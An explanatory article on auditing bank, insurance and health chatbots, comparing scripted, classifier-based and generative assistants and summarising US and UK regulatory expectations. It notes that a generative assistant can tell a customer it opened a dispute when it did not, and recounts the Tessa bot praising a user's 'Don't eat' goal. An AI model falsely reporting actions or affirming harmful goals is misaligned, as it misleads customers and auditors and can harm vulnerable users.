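# Auditing Customer Assistants in Banking, Insurance and Healthcare: What Is Lost When Scripted Bots Give Way to Learned Policies

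## How scripted and generative assistants decide what to say

Banks, insurers and health organisations use chatbots, programs that converse with people in writing or speech, to answer customers who would otherwise wait for a human agent. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), states that more than 98 million people, about 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and that all ten of the country's largest commercial banks had one. At the time, much of the industry relied on bots that could only return prewritten replies. Newer assistants compose their replies with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, and some can also act on the customer's account.

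Reviewers have to approve such an assistant before customers use it, and auditors may have to examine it after a complaint. A patient reviewer could read every reply a scripted bot could give, but generative assistants have no such list of replies. The other losses for an auditor depend on which steps people wrote down and which steps training produced. This is easiest to see by following one message through three systems.

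A hypothetical bank's assistant handles 5 million conversations a year, with a little over seven replies in each, or about 100,000 replies a day. One customer types an ordinary message, "there's a $480 payment on my card I never made". The CFPB points out that a bank is expected, both by customers and by law, to notice when somebody is disputing a transaction. The assistant has to recognise the dispute even though the customer never uses that word, and a dispute case must then actually be opened.

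### A decision tree

In a scripted bot, people write every reply in advance, and the bot selects among them using menus, keywords or a decision tree. A designer lays out every branch of a decision tree, and the customer moves through it mainly by tapping buttons rather than typing. At a bank, for example, a customer might tap "Cards", then "A payment I don't recognise". The bot then displays the text that a writer drafted for that choice and a compliance officer approved, with a link to the dispute form.

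A keyword bot checks the sentence only for words on a list. This customer's message contains neither "dispute" nor "fraud", but "card" and "payment" may well be on the list for paying off a credit card bill, so the customer could easily end up reading about due dates. The CFPB describes the general weakness that a bot may recognize a dispute only from specific words or phrasings. This failure is bad for the customer but easy to explain, because a person wrote the list and anyone can read it.

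### A retrieval-template bot

A retrieval-template bot lets the customer type freely. A trained classifier predicts what the customer wants, and the bot returns the approved text stored for that request.

An intent is a kind of request that the bot can recognise. In *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) published BANKING77, a collection of 13,083 banking queries, each filed under one of 77 intents. The $480 message belongs under `card_payment_not_recognised`, one of the intents listed in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BANKING77*. The list also includes closely related intents, such as `compromised_card`, `transaction_charged_twice` and `request_refund`.

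The classifier first converts the sentence into a long row of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A small neural network then turns that row into 77 scores that add up to 1. Training on the filed examples adjusted the network until it connected "I never made" with an unrecognised payment, without anyone writing a rule for it.

The bot then compares the top intent's score with a confidence threshold set by a person. AWS's *nluIntentConfidenceThreshold*, a documentation page for Amazon's chatbot service Lex, gives an example in which the developer has set the threshold at 0.80 and the best intent scores only 0.70, so Lex ranks a fallback intent above it. Suppose the $480 message scores 0.91 for an unrecognised card payment. That clears the threshold, so the bot looks up the stored text for that intent. If the message had scored 0.55, with `compromised_card` close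 behind, the bot would have used the fallback response, also written by a person, perhaps an apology and a transfer to a human agent.

So people wrote everything except the sorting. The sorting goes wrong fairly often. The classifiers that Casanueva and colleagues tested filed about 93% of test queries correctly when they had all the training examples to learn from, and about 85% when they had ten per intent. If the bank's classifier did as well as the better of those figures, and each reply depended on one classification, some 7,000 replies a day would start from a misfiled message, less whatever the threshold caught. (That is arithmetic, not a measurement of any bank.)

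Intent classifiers make errors partly because some training examples appear to be mislabeled. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas found that over 1,400 of the 10,003 training queries, or 14%, may have the wrong label, and removing those queries improved their classifier. Labels also depend on convention. In one case from *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), a large language model classified "How do I locate my card?" as a lost or stolen card query, as many people would, but the dataset labels it card arrival. A much simpler classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored examples, got it right because the examples included "Where is my card?". Other messages fit no single intent. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I lost my wallet", which could call for blocking a card or replacing one.

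All these errors are limited, though, because customers can only receive sentences that someone at the bank has read. The $480 customer might still get the text about duplicate charges, wait for the payment to drop off the statement, and lose a week, which is real harm.

Once a model writes even one line, an assistant's replies are no longer limited to stored texts. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) describes a system that responds to ambiguous messages with a clarifying question worded by a language model. In one example, somebody in a distant town has compromised a customer's account. Two intents remained possible, a compromised card and a cash withdrawal that the customer does not recognise. The model's question gave the second as "your card not recognised for cash withdrawal", which describes a different problem, a cash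 machine rejecting the card. A writer reviewing stored texts would probably have caught the error.

### A generative assistant

In a generative assistant, a large language model writes each reply and may also choose actions. When the $480 message arrives, the bank's software assembles a long text for the model to continue. This text contains standing instructions from staff (answer only about this bank's products, never promise a refund), the conversation so far, and passages from the bank's documents.

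People wrote those passages, but trained components usually pick them, so training affects the answer at several steps before the reply begins. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps at Ryt Bank, a licensed Malaysian bank whose customers can make payments by chatting. A message first goes through a guardrail, a separate component that checks a message, reply or tool call and can block or change it. Ryt's guardrail is itself a language model. Another model then classifies the message as a payment request or a question. If it is a question, a model rewrites it to stand on its own, so that "How many can I save?" becomes a question about how many favourite payees the customer can save. The software then searches a store of bank documents for text close in meaning, ranks the results, and sends the best passages to the model that composes the answer.

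The model then generates the reply one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "I'm sorry to hear that. I can", the word "see" might get 40%, "help" 35%, and thousands of other words the rest. The software picks one word at random according to these probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Sampling is one reason two customers who send the same message can get different replies, but replies can differ even when the software always picks the most likely word.

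A model's replies to the same question can differ in content as well as style. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit for restricting what language models produce. To catch invented facts, the toolkit samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree, on the reasoning that inventions tend to differ from one sample to the next. There are also too many possible replies to read beforehand. Even if a model had only two plausible words at each of forty points in a reply, it could produce 2⁴⁰ different replies, about a trillion.

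The model can also produce a tool call, which is a request for another system to do something, such as read an account or open a dispute. In the $480 case, it might request the customer's recent card transactions. Ordinary code runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps with a question about whether a payment from last Thursday is the one the customer means. If the customer confirms, the model may then produce a request to dispute that payment. Programmers wrote the code that reads accounts and opens disputes, but the model's output determines when that code is called and with what details.

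How much that choice matters depends on the checks that follow it. In the Ryt Bank assistant described by Chua and colleagues, the model extracts the recipient, the amount and the other details of a payment from the chat. A validator then tests the details against banking rules, the bank's back-end systems check the balance and screen for money laundering, and the customer has to press Approve before any money moves. Assistants like this, in which a model handles some steps and ordinary code handles the others, are called hybrid assistants.

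A generative assistant can tell a customer "I've opened a dispute for you" without opening one, because the sentence and the tool call that opens the dispute are separate outputs of the model. In a scripted bot, a programmer can make that sentence appear only after the action succeeds, and the rule then applies to all customers. A complaint quoted by the CFPB describes a similar failure at a bank's chat service, though the agents involved may well have been human. The customer was told that the bank would open a dispute and give a conditional credit within 48 hours. Days later there was no credit, and a second chat agent confirmed that the first had never opened the dispute.

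### Learned policies, and why industry avoided them

Dialogue researchers call the part of a system that picks the next move its policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Paek, 2006) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, written π: S → A. The state is the information available to the system, such as the conversation so far and the customer's account data. The action is the next reply or operation. Every assistant has a policy in this sense. In a decision-tree assistant, the policy is the flowchart. A learned policy chooses the next reply or action based on training rather than written rules.

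The retrieval-template bot contained a learned part that influenced which reply the customer got, but that part could output only 77 labels, and a written table matched each label to an approved text. In the generative assistant, the state is the whole assembled text and the action is the next word or tool call. The bank's instructions are part of the state, so they influence the policy without replacing it. An instruction such as "never promise a refund" makes a promise less likely but still possible. Bocklisch and colleagues note that when a language model runs the whole conversation, the developer does not control the task logic, and they advise against relying on a model to keep track of a set of steps and branching conditions. They have an interest in the matter because they work for Rasa, which makes software for a more controlled design, but their point about where the task logic is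 located still holds.

Through the 2000s, researchers used reinforcement learning to train policies for telephone systems. They gave the system a numerical reward for completing a task, such as a booking, and a small penalty for each extra exchange, and an algorithm searched for the policy with the highest expected total. Companies mostly chose not to use these policies. *Where Do We Go from Here?* (Pieraccini and Huerta, 2008) calls the standard they followed VUI-completeness, after "voice user interface": "No unpredictable user input should ever lead to unforeseeable behaviour." Callers either completed the task as specified or were passed to a fallback, such as transfer to an operator. To meet this standard, designers drew a graph of every state the dialogue could reach and fixed the wording of every prompt, and the client approved the design.

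Paek adds a more practical reason. Suppose a client complains about one odd action several exchanges into a call. If the conditions are hand-written, the developer can find the relevant line and change it. In a learned policy, the actions depend on one another, so changing one may mean altering the rewards or the definition of the states, which can change other behaviour too. Adding even one variable to the state means learning the entire policy again. According to Paek, developers already preferred hand-written grammars to statistical language models because they could predict exactly what an edit would do.

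*Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* (Paek and Pieraccini, 2008) presented the industry's view to academic researchers. Developers rejected full automation as an uncontrollable black box, according to Putois, Laroche and Bretier's summary of that paper in *Enhanced Monitoring Tools and Online Dialogue Optimisation* (2010). The three worked at Orange Labs in France and nevertheless put learning into a live service, a phone line for reporting landline faults that took millions of calls a year. Their algorithm could choose whether to offer the caller an appointment or ask for a preferred time, and whether the recorded voice should use "I" or "we". As in the retrieval-template bot, training selected only from options that people had written, and the designers could inspect each of the alternatives.

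### What auditability means

The client who signed off a call graph wanted something close to the auditability that a bank's auditor wants. Auditability is how far an outsider can use a system's specification, tests and records to establish what it could do, what it did and why. Auditors split this into narrower properties, such as whether a responsible person approved every reply beforehand and whether the same message always gets the same answer.

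Published definitions of auditability focus mostly on what a system did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a system auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during execution and after it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, in the Australian government's technical standard for AI, is somewhat broader and covers decisions and processes across the whole life of a system, from its requirements onwards. Somebody who has to approve an assistant next month first needs to know what it *could* do, and a flowchart shows nearly all of that,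 whereas a log of past conversations shows only a small part.

An assistant's accuracy is separate from how easily it can be audited. The keyword bot was wrong to send the $480 customer to a page about due dates, but an auditor could find the reason in a minute. A generative assistant might handle the same message better than most human agents would, yet the auditor might be unable to establish why it gave that reply or whether the next customer will get an equally good one.

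Safety is also separate from auditability. A guardrail can block a harmful payment, but whether anyone can check the system's conduct afterwards depends on what the record contains. Nian and colleagues define this precisely for rules that a machine can check. Testing a rule against a record has three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or compliance cannot be determined because the record lacks a field that the rule needs. Suppose a bank's assistant may open a dispute only after the customer confirms the payment. If the log includes the tool call but omits the confirmation, more entries of the same kind will not show whether the assistant followed the rule.

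The two aims can even conflict. Chua and colleagues present Ryt Bank's assistant as fully auditable, and its fixed order of steps and its Approve button do help. They also report that the system discards the customer's prompts, the model's inferences, the extracted fields and the decisions when a session ends, so that an attacker would find less to steal. That may be the right choice for the customer's privacy. But unless the bank keeps copies elsewhere, an auditor who arrives a week later could confirm from the bank's payment records that a transfer went through, and would have very little to show how the assistant came to propose it.

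## What an audit of a scripted bot proves, and what it misses

An auditor of a decision-tree bot has its script, a test copy and the logs of past conversations. Because the script contains every reply and every rule for choosing among them, the auditor can run six checks. Each check establishes one assurance property, a specific thing that an audit can show about a system.

### Six checks on a decision tree

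To start the audit, the bank exports all the bot's replies, and a compliance officer reads each one and accepts it or sends it back. In the $480 case, the officer might strike out "we will refund you within two days" because the bank's terms allow longer. Once the review is finished, the bot has prior approval, meaning that a responsible person has read and accepted every reply a customer can receive. Many replies have blanks that software fills with details such as a name or a balance. For these, the officer approves the wording and relies on the account system for the details.

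Next, a tester runs every path through the conversation before release, a method called exhaustive testing. Suppose the dispute section asks five questions with three options each. That gives 3⁵ = 243 paths, and at two minutes a path, one tester finishes in about eight hours. If the bot fails only for customers who choose "debit card", then "abroad", then "more than 60 days ago", the tester will find the failure, because the tested paths include that combination.

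The tester then runs some paths a second time to check for repeatability, which means that the same input under the same configuration gives the same result. The configuration includes the script version and the state of the account, since a blocked card may lead to a different branch. Without repeatability, a clean pass through all 243 paths would show only how the bot behaved on the day of the test.

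To test traceability, the auditor picks a reply from the log, such as the one that tells customers how long a dispute takes, and looks for the rule that selected it, the policy document behind it and the person responsible for the reply. A well-kept script records these in spreadsheet columns. Banks do not always fill in the columns, and if the responsible person is not listed, the auditor has nobody to ask about the rule.

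Change comparison means finding the effect of an update by comparing the old version with the new. Suppose two versions of a script differ only in the wording of one question, which customers reach after two choices. Three questions remain, counting the reworded one, so at most 27 of the 243 paths pass through it. The tester can rerun those in under an hour and skip the rest.

The last check is whether the log records every input, reply and action in a conversation. For a decision tree, this record can be very short. The version number, the buttons the customer pressed and the values that filled the blanks are enough to reconstruct every sentence on the screen, because the script will produce the same sentences again. Actions need their own entries, because a log may show that a customer reached the screen "Your dispute is open" without showing that the dispute system accepted the case.

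### Counting the paths

Exhaustive testing is the easiest of the six properties to lose, even for a bot with only buttons. With ten questions instead of five, the number of paths rises to 59,049, which would take one person nearly 2,000 hours to test, or about a year of work. A script can press the buttons much faster, but a person still has to decide the right result for each path.

A "back to main menu" button makes the number of paths infinite, since a customer can return to the menu any number of times. Testers can instead take every step from one screen to the next at least once. The five-question tree has at most 363 such steps, even if every branch has its own questions. This is a weaker test, because a failure may depend on how the customer reached a screen as well as on what they pressed there.

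There are far more possible inputs when customers can type. If they draw on a vocabulary of 5,000 words, a 20-word message can take 5,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁷⁴. Nearly all of these are nonsense, but if only one in 10⁵⁰ were something a customer might write, about 10²⁴ messages would remain.

An auditor can get around this with a keyword bot because its rules are readable. Suppose one rule answers any message containing "card" and "payment", but not "dispute", with the text about paying a card bill. The auditor can read that rule and know what the bot will do with every message it covers, including messages no customer has typed yet. A tester then needs only a few messages per rule to confirm that the code follows the rules. So testing can still be exhaustive in a useful sense, by covering every rule instead of every message.

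### What a classifier had already taken away

Even before any bank used a generative assistant, auditors could not check retrieval-template bots by reading rules alone. These bots use a trained classifier to match each message to an intent. The classifier has no written rules, so an auditor can't infer how it will treat an untested message. It may match "There's a payment I never made" to the right intent and "there's a payment that wasn't me" to the wrong one. The auditor therefore has to test a sample of messages and count the errors.

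The samples can be small. *Intent Classification for Bank Chatbots through LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a test on about 300 messages from a live bank chatbot, each labelled by hand with the correct intent. Using real messages is a strength, since customers phrase things in ways that a bank's writers would not. But for a bot with 77 intents, a test of that size would include only about four messages per intent on average, and fewer for rare intents. A classifier that misfiles a quarter of all messages about unrecognised payments would still have about a one in three chance of getting four out of four right.

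The label errors in BANKING77 affect testing as well as training. Casanueva and colleagues acknowledge that some of its intents partly overlap. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) mentions the criticism of the labels but reports results on the original ones so that readers can compare them with earlier work. That is reasonable in research, but for a bank it means that part of any error rate may come from the labels rather than the bot. Somebody has to decide which intent a borderline message belongs to before a tester can mark the bot wrong.

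Changes to the classifier are also hard to audit. Retraining it to separate two intents that it keeps confusing can change how it classifies messages about something else. An auditor would learn almost nothing from comparing the numbers inside the old and new versions line by line. The bank can run the same test messages through both versions and list those that were classified differently, but this again covers only a sample.

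The other properties mostly remain. The compliance officer can still read every reply, a fixed classifier normally gives the same message the same scores, and the log can store the message, the scores and the bot's reply. Traceability is only partial, because the auditor can tie the reply to its intent and its owner but cannot tie the intent to a written reason. Approvers had therefore relied on sampled testing for years, which was perhaps acceptable because the worst result of a misclassified message was an approved reply to the wrong question.

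### Complaints from bank customers

The CFPB's 2023 report on bank chatbots discusses how bad an approved reply can be when it answers the wrong question. Customers complained of what the report calls "doom loops", in which a bot repeats unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a person. The CFPB attributes these loops largely to problems the bot cannot handle.

One person received a debt collection notice from a company where they had no account. The online chat repeatedly asked the same questions, and each time redirected them to log in. Every reply could have passed prior approval, and every button could have worked. A tester with a test account would have logged in and reached the end of the path. The designers had not included this person's situation, so a list of the bot's paths would not include it either.

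In another complaint, a bank's mobile chatbot kept asking, without end, which account the customer was contacting it about. Path testing ought to catch this failure. Software can also search a decision tree for screens from which no route leads to an answer or a human agent, but that search would miss the login loop because people with accounts can get out of it.

Failures in handling disputes are harder to notice. Even when a bot recognises that a customer is disputing something, the CFPB notes, it may only be able to repeat the information that the customer says is wrong. The customer with the $480 payment might read that their card has a $480 payment on it from last Thursday. That reply is accurate and approved, but the customer already knew it. The CFPB also compares bots that accept only certain phrasings to a command line, where users have to know the right phrase, and expects this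 to be hardest on customers with limited English. An auditor who knows the keyword list and types the test messages in fluent English would not run into the problem.

The complaints show that such failures reached real customers, but they cannot show how often bots fail, because they come from customers frustrated enough to write to a regulator. A customer also usually cannot tell whether a decision tree, a classifier or a language model produced a reply. Complaints have continued. Banking Dive reported in June 2026 that the consumer group Protect Borrowers had written to the CFPB about errors at the card company Bilt, and that its allegations included poor service from AI chatbots.

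An approver who cites the CFPB report is citing a research paper, dated June 2023. The CFPB states in a footnote that it does not intend the paper to impose obligations or interpret any law. The duties to handle disputes come from the consumer finance laws. The chatbot report is not among the 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew in May 2025, which are listed in a Federal Register (2025) notice, or among the withdrawn items in Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a law firm's list last updated in April 2026. However, the CFPB said in the withdrawal notice that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require.

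The report may also become harder to find. In May 2026 the Bureau deleted all press releases and other newsroom items from before February 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Deletes All Public Statements Issued Before Trump Takeover* (2026). Four senators wrote in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) that the deletions covered thousands of pages, including original research and major reports. The chatbot report was still on the Bureau's website in July 2026 without an archive notice, but the Bureau had labelled its press release as archived and possibly outdated. A bank that relies on the report in its approval file would be wise to keep a copy.

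### The Tessa transcripts

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) draws on transcripts, whereas complaints give one side of a conversation, usually from memory. Their chatbot, Tessa, delivered a prevention programme of an introduction and eight conversations to women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. The researchers wrote its replies, adapting an earlier online programme that had shown moderate benefits when human moderators guided it. The software came from X2AI, a company that makes mental health chatbots. The study predates an update that gave Tessa generated replies.

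Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 comments, and Tessa sent about 105,000 replies. Seven of the researchers divided up the transcripts and reviewed them monthly from December to May. They spent at most 60 hours reading, or about 1.4 seconds per message, so they must have been closer to skimming than to reading carefully. They also held eight one-hour meetings about what to change. Reviewers had no scoring guide and flagged whatever seemed wrong to them, and nobody measured whether two reviewers would flag the same messages. The review probably missed some failures, but the ones it found are hard to dispute.

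Many of them were praise. Tessa asked users to name a few things that made them feel good about themselves. One answered, "I hate my appearance, my personality sucks, my family does not like me", and added that they had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Tessa also asked when users had felt best about their bodies. One wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones", and Tessa replied that it was awesome that the user could recognise a moment of confidence. When a user set "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, Tessa invited them to "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work".

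People who knew the subject wrote these replies, and each reads well after the answer its writer had in mind. Each could pass all six checks: a reviewer accepts the sentence, the path runs to its end, a second run gives the same result, the reply has a rule and an owner, no update has altered it, and the log shows it word for word. Such an audit proves what a bot can say, but none of the six checks covers whether a reply suits what the person has just written.

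The researchers also knew little about most of the users. A screening questionnaire was supposed to exclude anyone who already appeared to have an eating disorder, but only 210 users came through it. The other 2,199 came through social media, some anonymously. Praising users for naming a goal carries a different risk when they may already be ill.

A stricter version of the old audit might have caught some of Tessa's other failures. One user wrote that they would recognise "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations". The words "hurting myself" set off a crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts. The user said no, but the conversation then went in circles until they wrote "I broke the bot" and left for good. The module belonged to X2AI's wider platform, so a reviewer who read only the eight conversations would never have seen it. A reviewer who also read the vendor's trigger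 words would have found the problem, but might have been right to accept it. The researchers switched off other triggers, such as "change the subject", but kept the crisis module despite its false alarms because it might one day detect a real crisis.

An update in January 2020 caused another failure. The team added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID number, and some users then could not stop the messages. One typed "STOP" and "GO AWAY", confirmed that they wanted no more contact, and then received the reminder again. A comparison of the two versions would have shown a new reminder and no change to the opt-out wording. A tester would have had to rerun the opt-out path with the reminder active to find the fault, which is a reason to treat paths as possibly affected by an update even when their wording has not changed.

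Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based. As evidence they cite the "great qualities" reply and X2AI's proprietary algorithm, which judged whether a user's answer was positive, negative or unsure. They are right about the algorithm, and Chan and colleagues also call Tessa a hybrid. But the reply seems to be evidence of the opposite. Users who gave different answers all received the same sentence, as they would from a bot with one fixed reply per question, and the researchers fixed this by using the algorithm there so that negative answers got a different response. A better example for Sharp and colleagues would be the user who declined a challenge with "No, sorry" and got the reply meant for people who had accepted, which looks like a sorting error that banks' intent classifiers also make.

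The repairs were mostly small. The team replaced "Great!" and "Wonderful!" with neutral wording, wrote extra replies for negative answers, and made vague questions more specific. From 10 March 2020, after many of these changes, the reviewers went through 26,305 lines of user comments and found only several minor errors, none of which, in their judgement, harmed the user's experience. This is encouraging because the review covered about half of all the comments in the study. But the reviewers had also made the repairs, they still had no scoring guide, and they did not test whether users found the repaired bot better or benefited more from it.

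Under the revised script that the reviewers accepted, a user who set "Don't eat" as a goal would read, "Thanks for taking the time to think about this". The new reply no longer praises the plan but, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, it does not address it either. A writer who has to approve one reply for every possible answer tends to choose one that does not respond to any of them. The researchers expected that a bot able to react to what the user wrote would need a trained model and many more example conversations.

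## Finding out what evidence banking and insurance regulators expect

A bank that replaces its decision tree with a generative assistant can no longer show a supervisor a list of approved replies and a finished set of path tests. It is hard to find out what the supervisor would accept instead, because the US, the UK and the EU have no single audit standard for customer assistants. An auditor has to work with guidance on statistical models, rules on treating customers well and general AI law. The document that many US bank auditors would consult first does not apply.

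### US banks: the model risk guidance

From 2011, US banks checked their statistical models against SR 11-7, guidance issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. It covers model risk, the possible financial damage from decisions that rely on a model's output.

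The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes deterministic rule-based processes that have no such theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers neither a bank's decision tree nor the generative assistant that replaces it.

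The same footnote applies the guidance to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. That probably includes the classifier in a retrieval-template bot, although a bank could argue that a small classifier is not "complex". Oddly, the guidance then covers a bot that can only return approved text but not one that uses a language model to write its text. In a hybrid assistant, a small intent classifier could be in scope while the language model beside it is not. If a language model does the classifying, as at Ryt Bank, that step presumably falls out of scope too, even though the job is the same.

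The agencies describe sound practice for a classifier that is in scope. Developers start by stating the model's purpose clearly, and they test it on data it did not learn from, including data from a later period. A bank might train on last year's messages and test on this spring's. Validation, which checks whether the model performs as expected and identifies its limits, generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need forces an earlier launch, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. They also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

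Validation includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened. For the $480 case, the bank could count how many customers opened a dispute after the bot filed their messages under unrecognised payments. A more useful figure would be the number who phoned to open a dispute after the bot had sent them elsewhere, because those are the customers it missed. An auditor would also ask for an inventory of models, documentation of how the developers built each one, and monitoring reports. These principles apply to vendors' models, even when the vendor does not disclose its code.

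How much of this a bank does depends on the model's materiality, which combines the model's purpose with how much the bank's decisions rely on it. If a bank decides that a chat classifier is immaterial, it has to do little more than list the classifier, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. An auditor should probably ask for that decision and the reasons for it first.

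The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they leave open the possibility of action over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that stem from badly managed model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the Federal Reserve text, a bank's own risk management and governance determine which controls apply to generative AI, so an auditor of a generative assistant would be checking it against the bank's own policy.

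A bank can still follow the guidance voluntarily when it writes that policy. The statement of purpose, the independent challenge and the inventory carry over fairly easily to a generative assistant. Outcomes analysis is harder because later events don't show whether a composed reply was right, as they do for an estimate. Someone first has to decide what a good reply to the $480 message would contain.

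Approval files may also need updating, because their templates may still cite withdrawn documents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanies the new guidance, rescinds the agency's copy of the 2011 text, the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. An auditor should check the Federal Register for it before closing a file, although it would only gather comments and would not set a standard for banks to meet.

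The enforceable duties are in consumer law, and they apply however the bank's software works. If the $480 left the account through a debit card, the federal Regulation E applies. It generally gives the bank ten business days from the customer's notice to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime. The notice can be oral or written, and the bank must keep evidence of its compliance for two years. The bank therefore has to be able to show when the customer reported the payment, and the chat log may be the only record of that. An assistant that deletes the conversation at the end of the session would be hard to defend unless the bank stores the notice elsewhere.

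### UK banks and insurers: evidence of outcomes

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, expects firms to manage AI under frameworks they already follow, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The FCA has repeatedly said that it does not intend to write AI-specific rules. The two most relevant frameworks here are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of the business.

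The Consumer Duty requires a different kind of evidence from the six checks. Firms must monitor whether customers get good outcomes, and on 27 July 2026 the FCA published a review of how well they do it. According to CMS's *FCA Review* (2026), the regulator looked at firms' monitoring strategy, their use of data and testing, and their governance and culture. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports that a smaller firm may use a short list of indicators if it can show how it finds and deals with harm to customers.

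For the bank's assistant, this suggests comparing customers who reported an unrecognised payment in the chat with those who reported one by phone. If chat customers wait longer for a dispute to open, or give up more often, the bank has a problem regardless of what the assistant's replies look like. This comparison would also have caught some of the failures that the six checks miss. But it is possible only after customers have used the assistant, so it can't support the original approval by itself.

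WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) describes the FCA's view that using AI does not reduce senior managers' responsibility, even when the firm has outsourced the system. The firm should also understand the origin and limits of its training data, and monitor for drift, a gradual decline in how well a model performs. Understanding the training data is difficult when another company has trained a language model on much of the internet. The practical approach is probably for the bank to document the data it controls, such as its own policy documents and test messages, and test the model from outside.

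The largest UK banks also answer to a second regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees banks' financial soundness. Its model risk principles differ from the American text on the points that matter here. The PRA's definition of a model allows qualitative output, so a generated reply can count. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of the principles to complex rule-based methods that have a material bearing on business decisions, so a complicated decision tree might be covered too. The principles apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so a small bank could have neither system covered.

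### The Mills Review and the two FCA papers that followed

In January 2026 the FCA asked Sheldon Mills to lead a review of AI in retail financial services. The 147-page report, published on 6 July, makes seven recommendations. Because these are addressed to the FCA, a bank cannot breach them, but they are a good guide to what its supervisors will ask about next.

Freshfields (2026) interprets the report's main idea as a shift from assistance to delegation, with AI mattering more "when it moves from supporting action to taking action". For example, an assistant makes this move when it opens a payment dispute instead of explaining how to open one. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), a detailed summary by another law firm, describes a spectrum along which people move from doing and directing individual tasks to setting limits, granting permissions and watching results.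 A firm using AI has to decide where on this spectrum to place a person, for instance whether they approve each action beforehand or review only the exceptions.

According to the review, validating general-purpose models once is not enough because they can drift and degrade, and firms will probably need continuing monitoring and assurance, with controls over the whole system as well as the model. This is a large change from auditing scripted bots, where a finished set of path tests stayed valid until somebody edited the script.

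Its findings on records come close to the six assurance properties. The review notes that models may give different answers to similar questions, which makes it difficult to reconstruct what happened and why. Regulators and consumers will need to know what an agent did, on whose authority and with what result. The review uses the term "outcome data" for a record of what the agent did, what followed and whether it achieved its goal. Much of that discussion concerns agents that customers might one day use to deal with their bank, but it applies equally to the bank's own assistant. A transcript alone would leave out most of what the record would need in the $480 case: the customer's confirmation (the authority), the tool call and the case number that the dispute system returned (the action), and whether the customer got the money back or a reasoned refusal (the result).

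According to A&O Shearman, no firm that took part in the review argued for changing the senior managers regime, though many were working out how to keep complying with it. The review recommends that the FCA clarify how a senior manager can show "reasonable steps" when a system acts with more autonomy. It also recommends that a framework for AI agents include standards for evidence of control and auditability. Because these are only recommendations, an approver can't cite either as an existing standard.

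The FCA gave some clarification on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its talks with industry and its AI Lab. In one of the Lab's programmes, firms test AI systems in real conditions with regulatory support (FOW, 2026). LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the paper's three areas as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running). The lawyers advise firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. The paper also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

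For the $480 assistant, a comparison of this kind should start with vulnerable customers. A language model should handle the phrasing of people with limited English better than a keyword bot does, and the bank can check this by testing their messages separately instead of relying on an average across all customers. The FCA last changed its page on 1 December, six weeks after publication, so the approval file should contain a dated copy of the version the bank used.

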